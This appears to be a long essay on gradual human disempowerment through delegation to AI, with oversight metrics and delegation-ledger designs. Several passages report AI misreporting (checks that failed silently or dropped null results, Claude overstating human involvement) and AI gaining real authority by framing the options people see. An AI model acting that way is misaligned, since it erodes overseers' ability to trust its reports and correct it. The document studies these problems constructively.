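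People who avoid AI may also come under pressure to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect those who refuse to rely on AI to fall behind competitors who rely on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of companies that insist on close human oversight. They add that once much of public conversation passes through AI, people who don't use it will lose touch with that conversation, and may find it as hard to do without AI as to go to court without a lawyer.

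This pressure also makes the consent of those who do join less meaningful. The first firm in an industry to hand its pricing to an AI chooses freely, but the hundredth may have to choose between doing the same and closing. Nobody has threatened it, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense. Still, we can infer little from its agreement about whether it wanted an industry run this way.

We can't require consent from everyone affected. A baker doesn't need her rival's permission to open a shop across the street, and if everyone had a veto, hardly anything would change. Societies usually settle such matters by law, which also binds people who voted against it. They could legislate here too, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, they shouldn't wait long, because voting is one of the forms of influence that AI may weaken.

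### Is it really one transfer?

Critics can object that these people are handing their authority to different recipients. Dana's assistant comes from one company and her landlord's from another, and the two may bargain against each other over her rent. Authority spread over thousands of competing systems is much less dangerous than authority held by one.

That is a good reason to doubt that any single AI would end up in charge, but the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on one, because people can lose influence without anyone in particular gaining it. The systems may also be less separate than they look. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when important institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, their failures can become correlated. Suppose 10,000 firms use AI schedulers, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms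 have trouble on a typical day and the others can cover for them. If all the schedulers run on one model with the same 1% chance of failing, all 10,000 stop at once about one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but it is far harder to recover when every firm stops together.

Another objection is that people have relied on markets, doctors and civil servants for centuries without becoming powerless. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those arrangements consisted of people, who could resign or refuse, and that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still decides what to calculate, whereas AI may increasingly do both. This difference matters only if AI replaces people across most kinds of work. If some important jobs can still be done only by people, those people will keep some of their bargaining power.

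Competition might also restore control. If customers want to deal with people, some firms will offer that, and a firm whose AI makes foolish decisions should lose business to one that checks its AI's decisions. This probably works for faults that customers notice and can pay to avoid. But in Ithaca, competition from planes, buses and cars ended the train service. Competition also favours whatever is cheapest to run, which may not include human oversight.

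People might instead keep their influence by owning the AI systems and living off the profits. Kulveit and colleagues counter with Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example shows that owners can lose power, but in that case the power passed to other people.

None of these replies includes a complete remedy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since firms and countries would profit from getting around them. They also propose AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. That might help, but it would require people to delegate something else in order to protect them from delegating too much.

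### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. Experts judged the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

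Loss of agency wasn't among the five risks that the experts rated most severe, but they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, cost-effective precautions. Loss of agency wasn't one of the five risks that stayed above 10% under that assumption, so the experts' average for it lies between about 5% and 10%.

The study's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy, so harm far less severe than permanent disempowerment would qualify. But five years is a short time for a gradual process, and the researchers acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security threats better than slow social change. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. The estimate is evidence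 that many specialists take the risk seriously, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

A related risk, overreliance on AI, ranked only twentieth for severity, but it ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that the experts were thinking of risks outside their own fields.

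The experts in the study also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. People whom AI affects whether or not they use it, such as employees subject to its decisions, typically got a 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only a 2 or 3 for responsibility. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Users also ranked among the most vulnerable, and the experts assigned them at most moderate responsibility. Meta's terms for Muse, by contrast, make users responsible for Muse's transactions and don't cover effects on other people.

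## Measuring how much decision authority has been handed over

The experts in that study had to judge a loss of human agency that researchers have barely begun to measure, and it isn't obvious what to count even for one person.

### Why counting misleads

The number of permissions Dana has granted is a poor measure of how much authority she has handed over, because permission to renew library loans counts as much as permission to book travel. If she replaced all 24 permissions with "handle my admin", the count would fall to one, but she would have handed over more. Similarly, a Claude Code user with a single rule that allows any command has handed over far more than a user with fifty narrow rules. The count also stays the same if Dana stops checking the assistant's work, even though the assistant then decides more.

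Counting decisions isn't a much better measure. The assistant makes 735 decisions a month under her six main grants, but 600 of them are only about which folder an email goes in.

### Weighing each grant

A more useful measure would combine how often the assistant decides, how much each decision matters and how often Dana checks. One simple version is, for each grant,

authority handed over = decisions per month × stake per decision × share not really reviewed

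The stake is roughly what a bad decision would cost Dana in dollars, including the nuisance. She has reviewed a decision only if she looked closely enough to catch a bad one, so approving a draft unread doesn't count. The formula is an illustration, not an established metric, and the figures are invented.

| Grant | Decisions per month | Stake per decision | Share reviewed | Authority handed over |
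|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming email | 600 | $0.10 | 0 | 60 |
| Send routine replies | 100 | $2 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Reschedule meetings | 20 | $10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Reorder groceries | 8 | $40 | 0.25 | 240 |
| Pay bills under $50 | 6 | $30 | 0 | 180 |
| Book travel | 1 | $600 | 0.9 | 60 |
| Total | 735 | | | 800 |

The $800 a month is the total at stake in decisions that only the assistant really considered. Dana doesn't expect to lose all of it, because most of those decisions probably turn out fine.

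Email sorting makes up 82% of the decisions but only 7.5% of the total. Groceries and bills together account for 14 decisions a month and more than half the total. Travel has by far the highest stake, but Dana checks nearly every booking, so it adds no more than email sorting does. If she stopped checking, travel would rise from 60 to 600 and her total from 800 to 1,340, even though she had granted no new authority.

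The result depends heavily on guesses. If a bad reply costs her $5 instead of $2, the total is 1,040. The measure is therefore more useful for comparisons than as an absolute figure. If she uses the same guesses all year, her total rises from 60 in January to 320 in April, 560 in June and 800 in November. She can also see which grants to check first.

The share of decisions a person actually reviews is the hardest figure to estimate, because a click on "approve" is weak evidence of review. A better method is to plant occasional mistakes and check whether the person catches them. With Dana's agreement, the assistant's maker could occasionally insert a plainly wrong grocery order. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers nominally reviewed every command but caught few of the dangerous ones.

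### What the total leaves out

The formula counts a dollar at stake the same whether or not the decision can be reversed, even though Dana can return groceries but can't unsend an email. She could double the stake for replies, which would raise her total to 960, but the method gives her no way to determine that two is the right factor.

The formula also adds up the grants as if they had no effect on one another, although 24 grants make 276 pairs that could interact. Suppose Dana would catch half of all bad bill payments if the receipts reached her, but she catches none because the assistant files them away. Taking back email sorting would remove its 60 and halve the 180 for bills, reducing the total by 150. The table therefore understates the benefit of withdrawing email sorting, which looks like one of her smallest grants. Some pairs also create powers that the table doesn't list, such as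 the ability to reset her passwords.

Estimating 276 interactions would be unrealistic, so it is more practical to look for pairs in which one grant lets the assistant act and the other lets it control the evidence, and to list those pairs separately from the sum.

The table describes an ordinary month, not the worst month the grants would allow. Dana's bill permission has no limit on the number of bills, and her travel permission has no price limit. If an attacker took over the assistant, these missing limits would matter much more than her usual six bills and one trip.

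The total also leaves out how hard it would be to take a task back. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, calls for research on when people hand over control and how easily they can recover it, including how far their skills decay. Two people might both have a total of 800, but one could resume her tasks in an hour while the other no longer knows which bills she owes.

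### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a theory of why people stop reviewing decisions they delegate. It attributes the gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (actual control) to differences in knowledge. A manager can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows little about the options and their interests are reasonably close, overruling him risks a worse outcome. She therefore approves his proposal, and he has real authority because he is better informed.

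In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike at first. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability p, and the agent with probability q. Her favourite project would bring her B. The agent's favourite would bring her αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

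pB + (1 − p)qαB − the cost of finding out

The principal picks her own favourite option when she is informed and accepts the agent's favourite when only he is informed. If she is informed with probability p and he is independently informed with probability q, the agent has real authority in a share (1 − p)q of cases, although he never has the right to decide.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to propose hotels and keeps the final choice. She looks into the options 20% of the time, and the assistant knows them 90% of the time. The assistant then effectively chooses in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. With α = 0.8, she gets 0.776B before subtracting her effort. Looking into the options for half her trips would raise that to 0.86B. If the extra effort outweighs that gain, she is right not to bother. So a person can lose most of the real authority over a task through sensible choices.

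Overload makes this more likely. Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal with too many activities to follow loses effective control, and that urgent decisions have a similar effect. Dana has no more time to supervise 24 tasks in December than she had to supervise two in January. Each new grant can therefore increase the assistant's real authority over the tasks she handed over earlier, an effect the table also omits.

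The model fits AI less well in other respects. In the model, one of the main reasons to delegate is that a subordinate looks harder for good projects if he expects to get his way. An assistant presumably won't slack off because Dana might overrule it, so she largely loses this benefit, though she still saves time. Her standing grants also give away more than the right to propose, since the assistant acts before she can overrule it. She can only cancel the arrangement for the future.

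Reviewing a proposal doesn't guarantee real authority either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that an AI system can gain authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. If Dana studies nine out of ten travel plans but only compares the three hotels on the assistant's list, a review share of 0.9 overstates her authority.

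The company that trained the system may also hold some of this authority. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training that gives it values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when it had a legitimate reason to. An organisation that rewrites its prompts still can't remove limits the vendor set in training.

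### What override rates can show

An organisation might try to find out who has real authority by counting how often its staff override the AI. But a low override rate can mean either that staff rarely look into the AI's proposals or that the AI usually prefers the same options they do. A simple version of the same model shows why. Let α now be the probability that the AI's preferred option is also the person's, and assume the AI always has a proposal. A person who looks into a share p of the proposals will override p(1 − α) of them.

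In one office, staff check all of the AI's proposals and override 5%, so nothing they would have rejected gets through. In another, staff check one proposal in ten, but would reject half of all proposals if they checked every one. They also override 5% of the total, but another 45% go through that they would have rejected.

A high override rate suggests that people are checking, though they may be overruling good advice. To interpret a low rate, the organisation needs a separate estimate of how often people check, such as the share of planted mistakes they catch. The approval and interruption rates for Claude Code are also ambiguous without such an estimate.

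### Five levels of autonomy

Other researchers classify AI agents by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describe five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time |
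| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

The levels measure how far an agent works without its user, which the essay distinguishes from how much the agent can do. An agent that runs calculations unsupervised has high autonomy but can hardly affect anything. In Dana's table, the level is closest to the share not reviewed, and it doesn't account for the stake. One assistant can also be at different levels for different tasks. Dana is close to an observer when her assistant sorts her email, but she approves most of its travel bookings.

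The essay treats the level as the developer's choice, so even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user at every step. But users don't always play the role the developer gave them. The essay raises the question of how to keep level 4 from turning into meaningless rubber-stamping, where an approver still has to click but otherwise only observes.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent first without help and then with increasing user involvement until it completes its tasks well enough. The least involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. This test measures how much help the agent needs, but to measure delegation we would also need to know how attentive its users actually are.

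### Scoring a million actions

In its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic measured risk and autonomy one action at a time. Claude gave each of 998,481 tool calls a score from 1 to 10 for risk and another for autonomy. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as a payment service or a database, and these calls came from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

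Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

These figures are reassuring about single actions, but they have limitations. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. Its checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Because the sample consists of individual calls, agents that make many small calls dominate it, just as email sorting dominates a count of Dana's decisions.

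The larger problem is that Anthropic had no reliable way to link these calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell how they combined. If Dana's assistant had been in the sample, her December rebooking would have appeared as a few unrelated actions, such as moving a meeting or sending a polite message, each with a low risk score and nothing to show that they all concerned her.

### When people hand over their judgement

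Researchers can learn more from whole conversations than from single actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. They say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next.

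One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a mild case involving actions, someone asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision themselves. In a severe case, the person hands over many decisions in different parts of their life.

According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Rates also varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

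The researchers also found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values. Often, the user had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the AI.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that relies on immediate ratings could therefore miss the problem or train its models to make it worse. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or only the mix of people who left ratings.

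For cumulative delegation, the study's main weakness is that it rates each conversation separately. Someone who hands over two hundred decisions in one long conversation may get a "severe" rating, but the same decisions spread over two hundred short conversations may each be rated "mild" or "none". Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, but their rates measure how often a conversation looks worrying, not how many people have handed over much of their lives. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may miss patterns that build up over time, and suggests studying individual users.

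The ratings also come from an AI. More than 95% of them fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but that is a fairly lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

The study and Dana's table measure different things. Under the study's definitions, routine help with groceries and small bills would normally rate "none" because little about Dana's values depends on it, yet those two tasks make up over half her total of 800. An apology to her sister that she didn't write herself might involve almost no money but matter more to her than all the groceries.

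### Delegating the work and keeping the decisions

A person can hand over nearly all the work on a project and still control the result. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software who used AI agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. It handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She couldn't write the code or check it line by line, so agents wrote it and other agents reviewed most of it.

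She kept a few decisions for herself. She described each feature and approved the approach before an agent started. She tried the result in a private test version, and no change reached the live system without her explicit approval. She also decided which lessons the agents could save for later sessions, and she gave them no access to real patient data. Ferris and Bonilla call this asymmetric delegation. A simple count would show that she had handed over almost all the decisions, but weighting them by their stakes would give a much lower total.

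That lower figure would depend on her actually reviewing the work, which she could do only partly. She could see whether a page worked, but for hidden matters such as backups she relied on automated checks. Some confirmed that a backup step had run but not that the backup was usable. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report left out checks that had returned no result. If 85 of 100 checks pass, 5 fail and 10 return nothing, leaving out the 10 gives a pass rate of 94%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified slow but legitimate work as a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

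She solved this by recreating known failures to see whether the checks caught them, which is the planted-mistake method applied to software. The same test would make sense for Dana, because if the figures in her table come from the assistant's own log, any decision missing from the log lowers her total.

This is a single case, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of project records, and the woman was describing a system she had helped create. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her methods made the platform secure or reduced its faults. The case is evidence that someone can keep the important decisions while delegating most of the others, but not that people usually do.

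### Caps on accumulated authority

If we can roughly estimate the total, we can also cap it. Suppose Dana's assistant must get fresh approval before her total passes 500. Her first three main grants bring it to 320. The grocery permission in June would bring it to 560, so the assistant would have to ask her about the whole arrangement instead of only about groceries. She could raise the cap, refuse, or agree to check half the grocery decisions instead of a quarter, which would bring the total to 480.

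Like a privacy budget, a cap makes her weigh each addition against what she has already handed over. It also interrupts her much less often than asking about the total with every grant would. With caps at 250, 500 and 1,000, she would have been asked two broad questions during the year, in April and June.

The closest existing proposal is Feng and colleagues' *autonomy certificates*, which apply to products instead of people. An independent body would test an agent and set the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The same renewal rule could apply to a personal cap, but testing the assistant can't show that Dana has stopped reading what it sends her.

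A cap that applies only to new grants would also miss this. If Dana stops checking travel, her total passes 1,000 without the assistant needing any new permission. The maker would have to recalculate the total from actual use. When it goes over the cap, the assistant could start showing Dana every booking again until she decides what to do. Requiring another click would achieve little, because the total falls only if she really checks the bookings.

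Uncertainty in the estimates is a fairly small problem for a cap. If a bad reply costs Dana $5 instead of $2, she would pass 500 in April instead of June, and being asked two months early does her little harm. A more serious problem is that a total below the cap can still include a dangerous pair of grants, so such pairs need their own trigger.

A company also can't enforce a cap on grants it doesn't know about. If Dana moved her groceries and bills to a second company's assistant, one company would count 380 and the other 420. Both counts would be under the cap of 500, so neither company would ask her about the combined 800. To catch that, someone would need a delegation ledger, a record of every grant she has made to any AI system, including each grant's scope, date and status.

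## Delegation ledgers: recording what an AI has been authorised to decide

By December, Dana's delegation ledger would have 24 entries, one for each standing grant. A log of the assistant's actions couldn't replace the ledger, because it would leave out anything the assistant is authorised to do but hasn't done yet.

### What an entry contains

The entry for her August permission to pay bills might look like this:

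| Field | Entry 16 |
|---|---|
| Principal | Dana |
| Agent | Her assistant, with the version of the model behind it |
| Action | Pay bills |
| Resource | Her current account |
| Limit | Under $50 per bill, any number of bills |
| Purpose | Avoid late fees |
| Date | 14 August |
| Expiry | None |
| How she consented | Tapped "always allow" on a payment prompt |
| Parent grant | None, because Dana made this grant herself |
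| Status | Active |

Filling in the fields makes missing limits easy to see. For instance, the entry names the account but not whom the assistant may pay, so the airline's $45 change fee went through in December. If the entry had listed only her electricity, water and phone companies as payees, the assistant would have had to ask her before paying the fee.

The field that records how Dana consented helps anyone who later has to judge the entry. A rule she typed herself is good evidence that she wanted it. A tap on a prompt is weaker evidence, and a default she never changed may be no evidence at all.

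### Recording, narrowing, revoking and querying

The ledger software should add an entry whenever Dana grants authority, and also when she starts using a product whose defaults let it act without asking her. Otherwise, the ledger will omit authority she gave without clicking anything.

If she later narrows entry 16 to three companies and $200 a month, the software should keep the old entry and add a new one that supersedes it. Then, if she disputes a payment from October, she can look up what the assistant was allowed to do that month.

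To revoke a grant, the software has to mark the entry as revoked and stop the assistant from using the permission. The second step is harder because the ledger is only a record, and a different program lets payments through. When Michael and Roesner withdrew Claude Cowork's access to a folder, old sessions kept their access, so a ledger that listed the permission as revoked would have been wrong.

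The main reason to keep all the entries in one place is so that they can be searched together. Dana could ask which grants were in force on 31 May and get a list of ten. She could also ask how much the assistant could spend on bills in a month, and would find that entry 16 sets no maximum, while the narrowed version sets it at $200. She could also search for risky pairs of grants, such as bill payments and email sorting.

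### Parts that already exist

Much of the technology for a ledger already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Once the traveller approves, the calendar receives a *token*, a digital pass that it shows to the airline instead of a password. The token carries *scopes*, short labels for what its holder may do, such as "read itinerary".

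Scopes are too coarse for most of Dana's ledger because a label like "payments" doesn't include an amount or a payee. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, replaces the label with structured details. A request to pay her electricity bill could specify the action, the account, the company and the amount, which would fill about half the fields in entry 16.

Another extension, Token Exchange, lets a service swap one token for another that names both Dana and the assistant acting for her. Without something like this, the assistant may reuse Dana's own token, and her bank then can't tell which of them made a payment.

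*AI Identity* (2026) explains why plain OAuth is poorly suited to AI agents. The standard assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Agents often act long after the person has left, and they may use several services for a single task. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to let agents impersonate their users or give them broad, permanent keys. Another standard, CIBA, lets an absent person approve a request on a separate device, such as their phone. Dana can then give approval while she is out, but she also receives another prompt that she might approve without reading.

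Privacy specialists have developed a record called the *consent receipt*. The person who agreed gets a copy showing who will use their data, for what purpose and how to withdraw. ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification from 2023, sets out a common structure for such records, which would let software gather Dana's receipts from many companies into one list. However, the specification deals with consent to the use of personal data, so a receipt wouldn't normally include, say, a spending limit.

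Payments need stronger proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed instructions that authorise an agent to spend money. Dana could sign a mandate for one trip at up to $600. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this limits her possible loss and leaves evidence of authorisation that is hard to deny later. But the protocol can't check whether the agent did the job well, and it has no built-in way to recover the money. If the agent books the wrong flight for $580, the mandate proves that Dana authorised the spending but doesn't help her get a refund.

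The ledger must also be protected from undetected editing, especially by a company that might be liable for a mistake. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 16, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 17. They could recalculate every later code too, so an independent party needs to keep a copy of the latest code. Public logs of website security certificates use a related method. A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to the record, but not a grant of authority that nobody recorded.

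### Designs for AI agents

South and colleagues combine several of these parts into a system for AI agents. Dana would first log in to an identity provider, a company that confirms who she is, and register her assistant there. She would then sign a *delegation token* that refers to both her identity and the assistant's. The token could include the limits of the permission, its expiry time, an address for checking whether Dana has revoked it, and another for logging the assistant's actions. A travel site that receives the token can check these details before it sells a ticket.

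Dana wouldn't have to write the limits in code. In one of their examples, a user tells an AI system in plain English that the agent may use one project's files but not the financial folders. The system translates this into a formal rule, and the user checks the translation. The researchers prefer formal rules for enforcement because ordinary software can apply them reliably, even if someone tricks the AI. They concede that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that longer rules are harder to check. An entry can also go out of date, for example when someone moves sensitive files into a folder the agent is already allowed to read.

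Tomašev and colleagues address more directly how grants combine. They suggest writing permission rules in a form that software can test before an organisation uses them, so that the organisation can verify the combined effect of many grants. For Dana, one such rule might be that no agent may both pay bills and file the messages about those payments. The software would then have flagged the August permission, which looks harmless by itself. Somebody still has to think of the rule first, and the framework doesn't list dangerous combinations.

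The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for organisations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions. They ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation, how to keep a tamper-proof log of those actions, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when its actions can't be fully predicted. They also ask how to judge how sensitive data is once an agent has combined it, which is the aggregation problem in an office setting. Their draft concentrates on agents inside companies, where agents' actions are easier to see, and leaves individuals' agents for later.

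The draft drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October 2026 NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which also covers consumers. According to Biometric Update's summary of its ten principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. Dana's 24 grants would not qualify as temporary access, because none of them expires. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans to test example systems before publishing a practical guide.

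| Part | What it could add to a ledger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | Broad kinds of permitted action | In wide use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Amounts, payees and similar limits | Published standard |
| Token Exchange | Which agent is acting for which person | Published standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 27560 | A common format for records of consent | Published specification |
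| Google's payment mandates | Signed spending limits | Published protocol |
| Tamper-evident logs | Proof that nobody has changed old entries | In wide use for website certificates |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | A signed link between person, agent and limits | Proposal |
| Tomašev and colleagues' rule checks | Warnings about combinations of grants | Proposal |

Dana's bank may not use a standard even after it is published. NIST notes that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, but that broad permissions based on a person's role persist. The main obstacle to a decent ledger may therefore be getting companies to use and connect the tools they already have.

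### Chains of delegation

Dana's assistant might rebook her flight by asking a travel company's agent, which could then ask the airline's agent. Dana dealt only with her assistant, so the ledger needs an entry for each handover, with the earlier grant in the parent field. Anyone who follows those fields back from the airline's agent should reach a grant that Dana made.

The usual safeguard is that authority must not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to an identity standard built on OAuth, requires that no agent pass on more authority than it has, and that services check the whole chain of delegation. In a ledger, this would mean accepting a new entry only if its actions and resources fall within its parent's, its limit is no higher and its expiry is no later. The existing Token Exchange standard is less strict.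 A token can list all the earlier agents, but a service isn't supposed to consider them when it decides whether to allow access.

Software can also build the rule into the token. Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens based on *macaroons*, an existing design in which any holder can add a restriction, such as "this folder only" or "read only". The software calculates a new signature from the old one and the added restriction. The next agent receives only the new signature and can't calculate the old one from it, so it can't remove the restriction.

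Even if each handover passes on less authority than the delegator holds, the total can grow when one agent delegates to several others. Suppose Dana lets her assistant spend $200 a month, and it authorises a travel agent and a grocery agent to spend $150 each. Together, the two agents can spend $300. To prevent this, the ledger has to deduct each handover from what remains. After the first $150, the assistant would have only $50 left to spend or pass on.

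Dana also can't supervise an agent she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the next one's work and send a signed report up the chain. They also propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for new authority. The first option would save Dana from tracing a mistake through three companies. The second would give her another prompt to answer, but at a point where the decision probably matters.

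### How consent degrades along the chain

An agent can stay within its formal permissions and still do something the principal never had in mind. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) examines this in robots that pass tasks to one another. In one scenario, a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot asks a second robot to handle the kitchen, and the second arranges for a third to throw out expired items. Each robot may have interpreted its task reasonably, but most people wouldn't think that tidying includes throwing out their belongings. The third robot also has no access to the original conversation, and the resident may have changed their mind by the time it acts.

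Haklidir's design therefore stores consent as a structured record, which includes explicit exclusions and a setting for whether a robot may delegate at all. Unless the person changes it, the answer is no. Software then compares what the last robot believes it may do with what the person originally allowed:

scope creep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

Here S₀ is the set of actions the person authorised, Cₙ is the set that the last robot treats as authorised, and the vertical bars count the items in a set. If the robot treats ten actions as authorised and the person allowed only eight of them, scope creep is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. Like counting Dana's permissions, the formula has the weakness of treating every action as equally important. One unauthorised operation among 100 permitted errands would score only about 0.01.

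A second score decides when to ask the person again. It combines how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many times robots have passed the task on and how vague the original wording was. In a worked example, a patient has agreed to "daily care", and after a series of handovers a bedside robot is about to give them medicine. The four ratings, each between 0 and 1, are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives

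0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and can go ahead.

These numbers are illustrative, and Haklidir notes that someone would have to calibrate them for each setting. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot could give the medicine based on the score alone. The design also requires the robot to get direct consent for any action it can't undo, and this simpler rule looks more dependable. Haklidir treats physical irreversibility as what sets robots apart from software agents, but Dana's assistant can't undo some actions either, such as sending an email.

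A delegation ledger entry far down the chain should include the principal's original words and their date. The airline's agent would then have some chance of noticing that "book travel", an instruction from November, might not cover flying Dana out a day early.

### Where ledgers break

Dana's permissions are spread over many companies. Her bank has one list of connected services, her email provider has another, and a second company's assistant would have a third. If agents carry their authority in tokens, there may be no list at all. The Decentralized Identity Foundation contrasts the older method of editing a list of people with access with checking whether a request comes with proof of authorisation. Portable proof makes access easier to share, but an agent can pass the proof on without anyone having to update a list.

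One possible remedy is to let Dana set her rules in one place. South and colleagues describe User-Managed Access, an existing extension of OAuth that could send a person's rules from one place to all their agents. It would work only for agents and services that support it, and Dana can't force a company to support it.

A ledger also can't record authority that people hand over by habit, as when Dana accepts the first hotel her assistant suggests each month. The software could note that she accepted twelve first suggestions in a row, but it should record that separately from her grants. Salerno and colleagues warned against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and an entry inferred from habit would do that. A very broad grant such as "handle my admin" does produce an entry, but the entry contains almost no information.

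The ledger may also go unread. Dana's 24 entries have eleven fields each, or 264 pieces of information in total, most of them dull. People who skip a one-line prompt seem unlikely to read a table that long, even if it is tamper-evident. An AI-written summary might help, but Dana would then have to trust the summary.

Gathering scattered grants into one complete ledger would also create a new collection of personal data that someone has to protect. Dana's would show where she banks, how often she travels and which tasks she no longer checks. A thief who read entry 16 would know to take $49 at a time. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every authorisation could track a person's agents across services and build a detailed profile of their behaviour. They suggest giving Dana a different pseudonym at each service, or using credentials that let her agent disclose only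 the facts each service needs. Both would limit what outsiders learn, but whoever keeps the full ledger could still read all of it.

### Evidence that records change behaviour

None of these designs comes with evidence that keeping a ledger changes what principals do. South and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues, and Haklidir all propose systems without testing them on users, and NIST has not yet published its guide. Dana might read entry 16 and add a monthly limit, or she might glance at it and change nothing. A long list of permissions that have caused no trouble could even reassure her enough to grant more.

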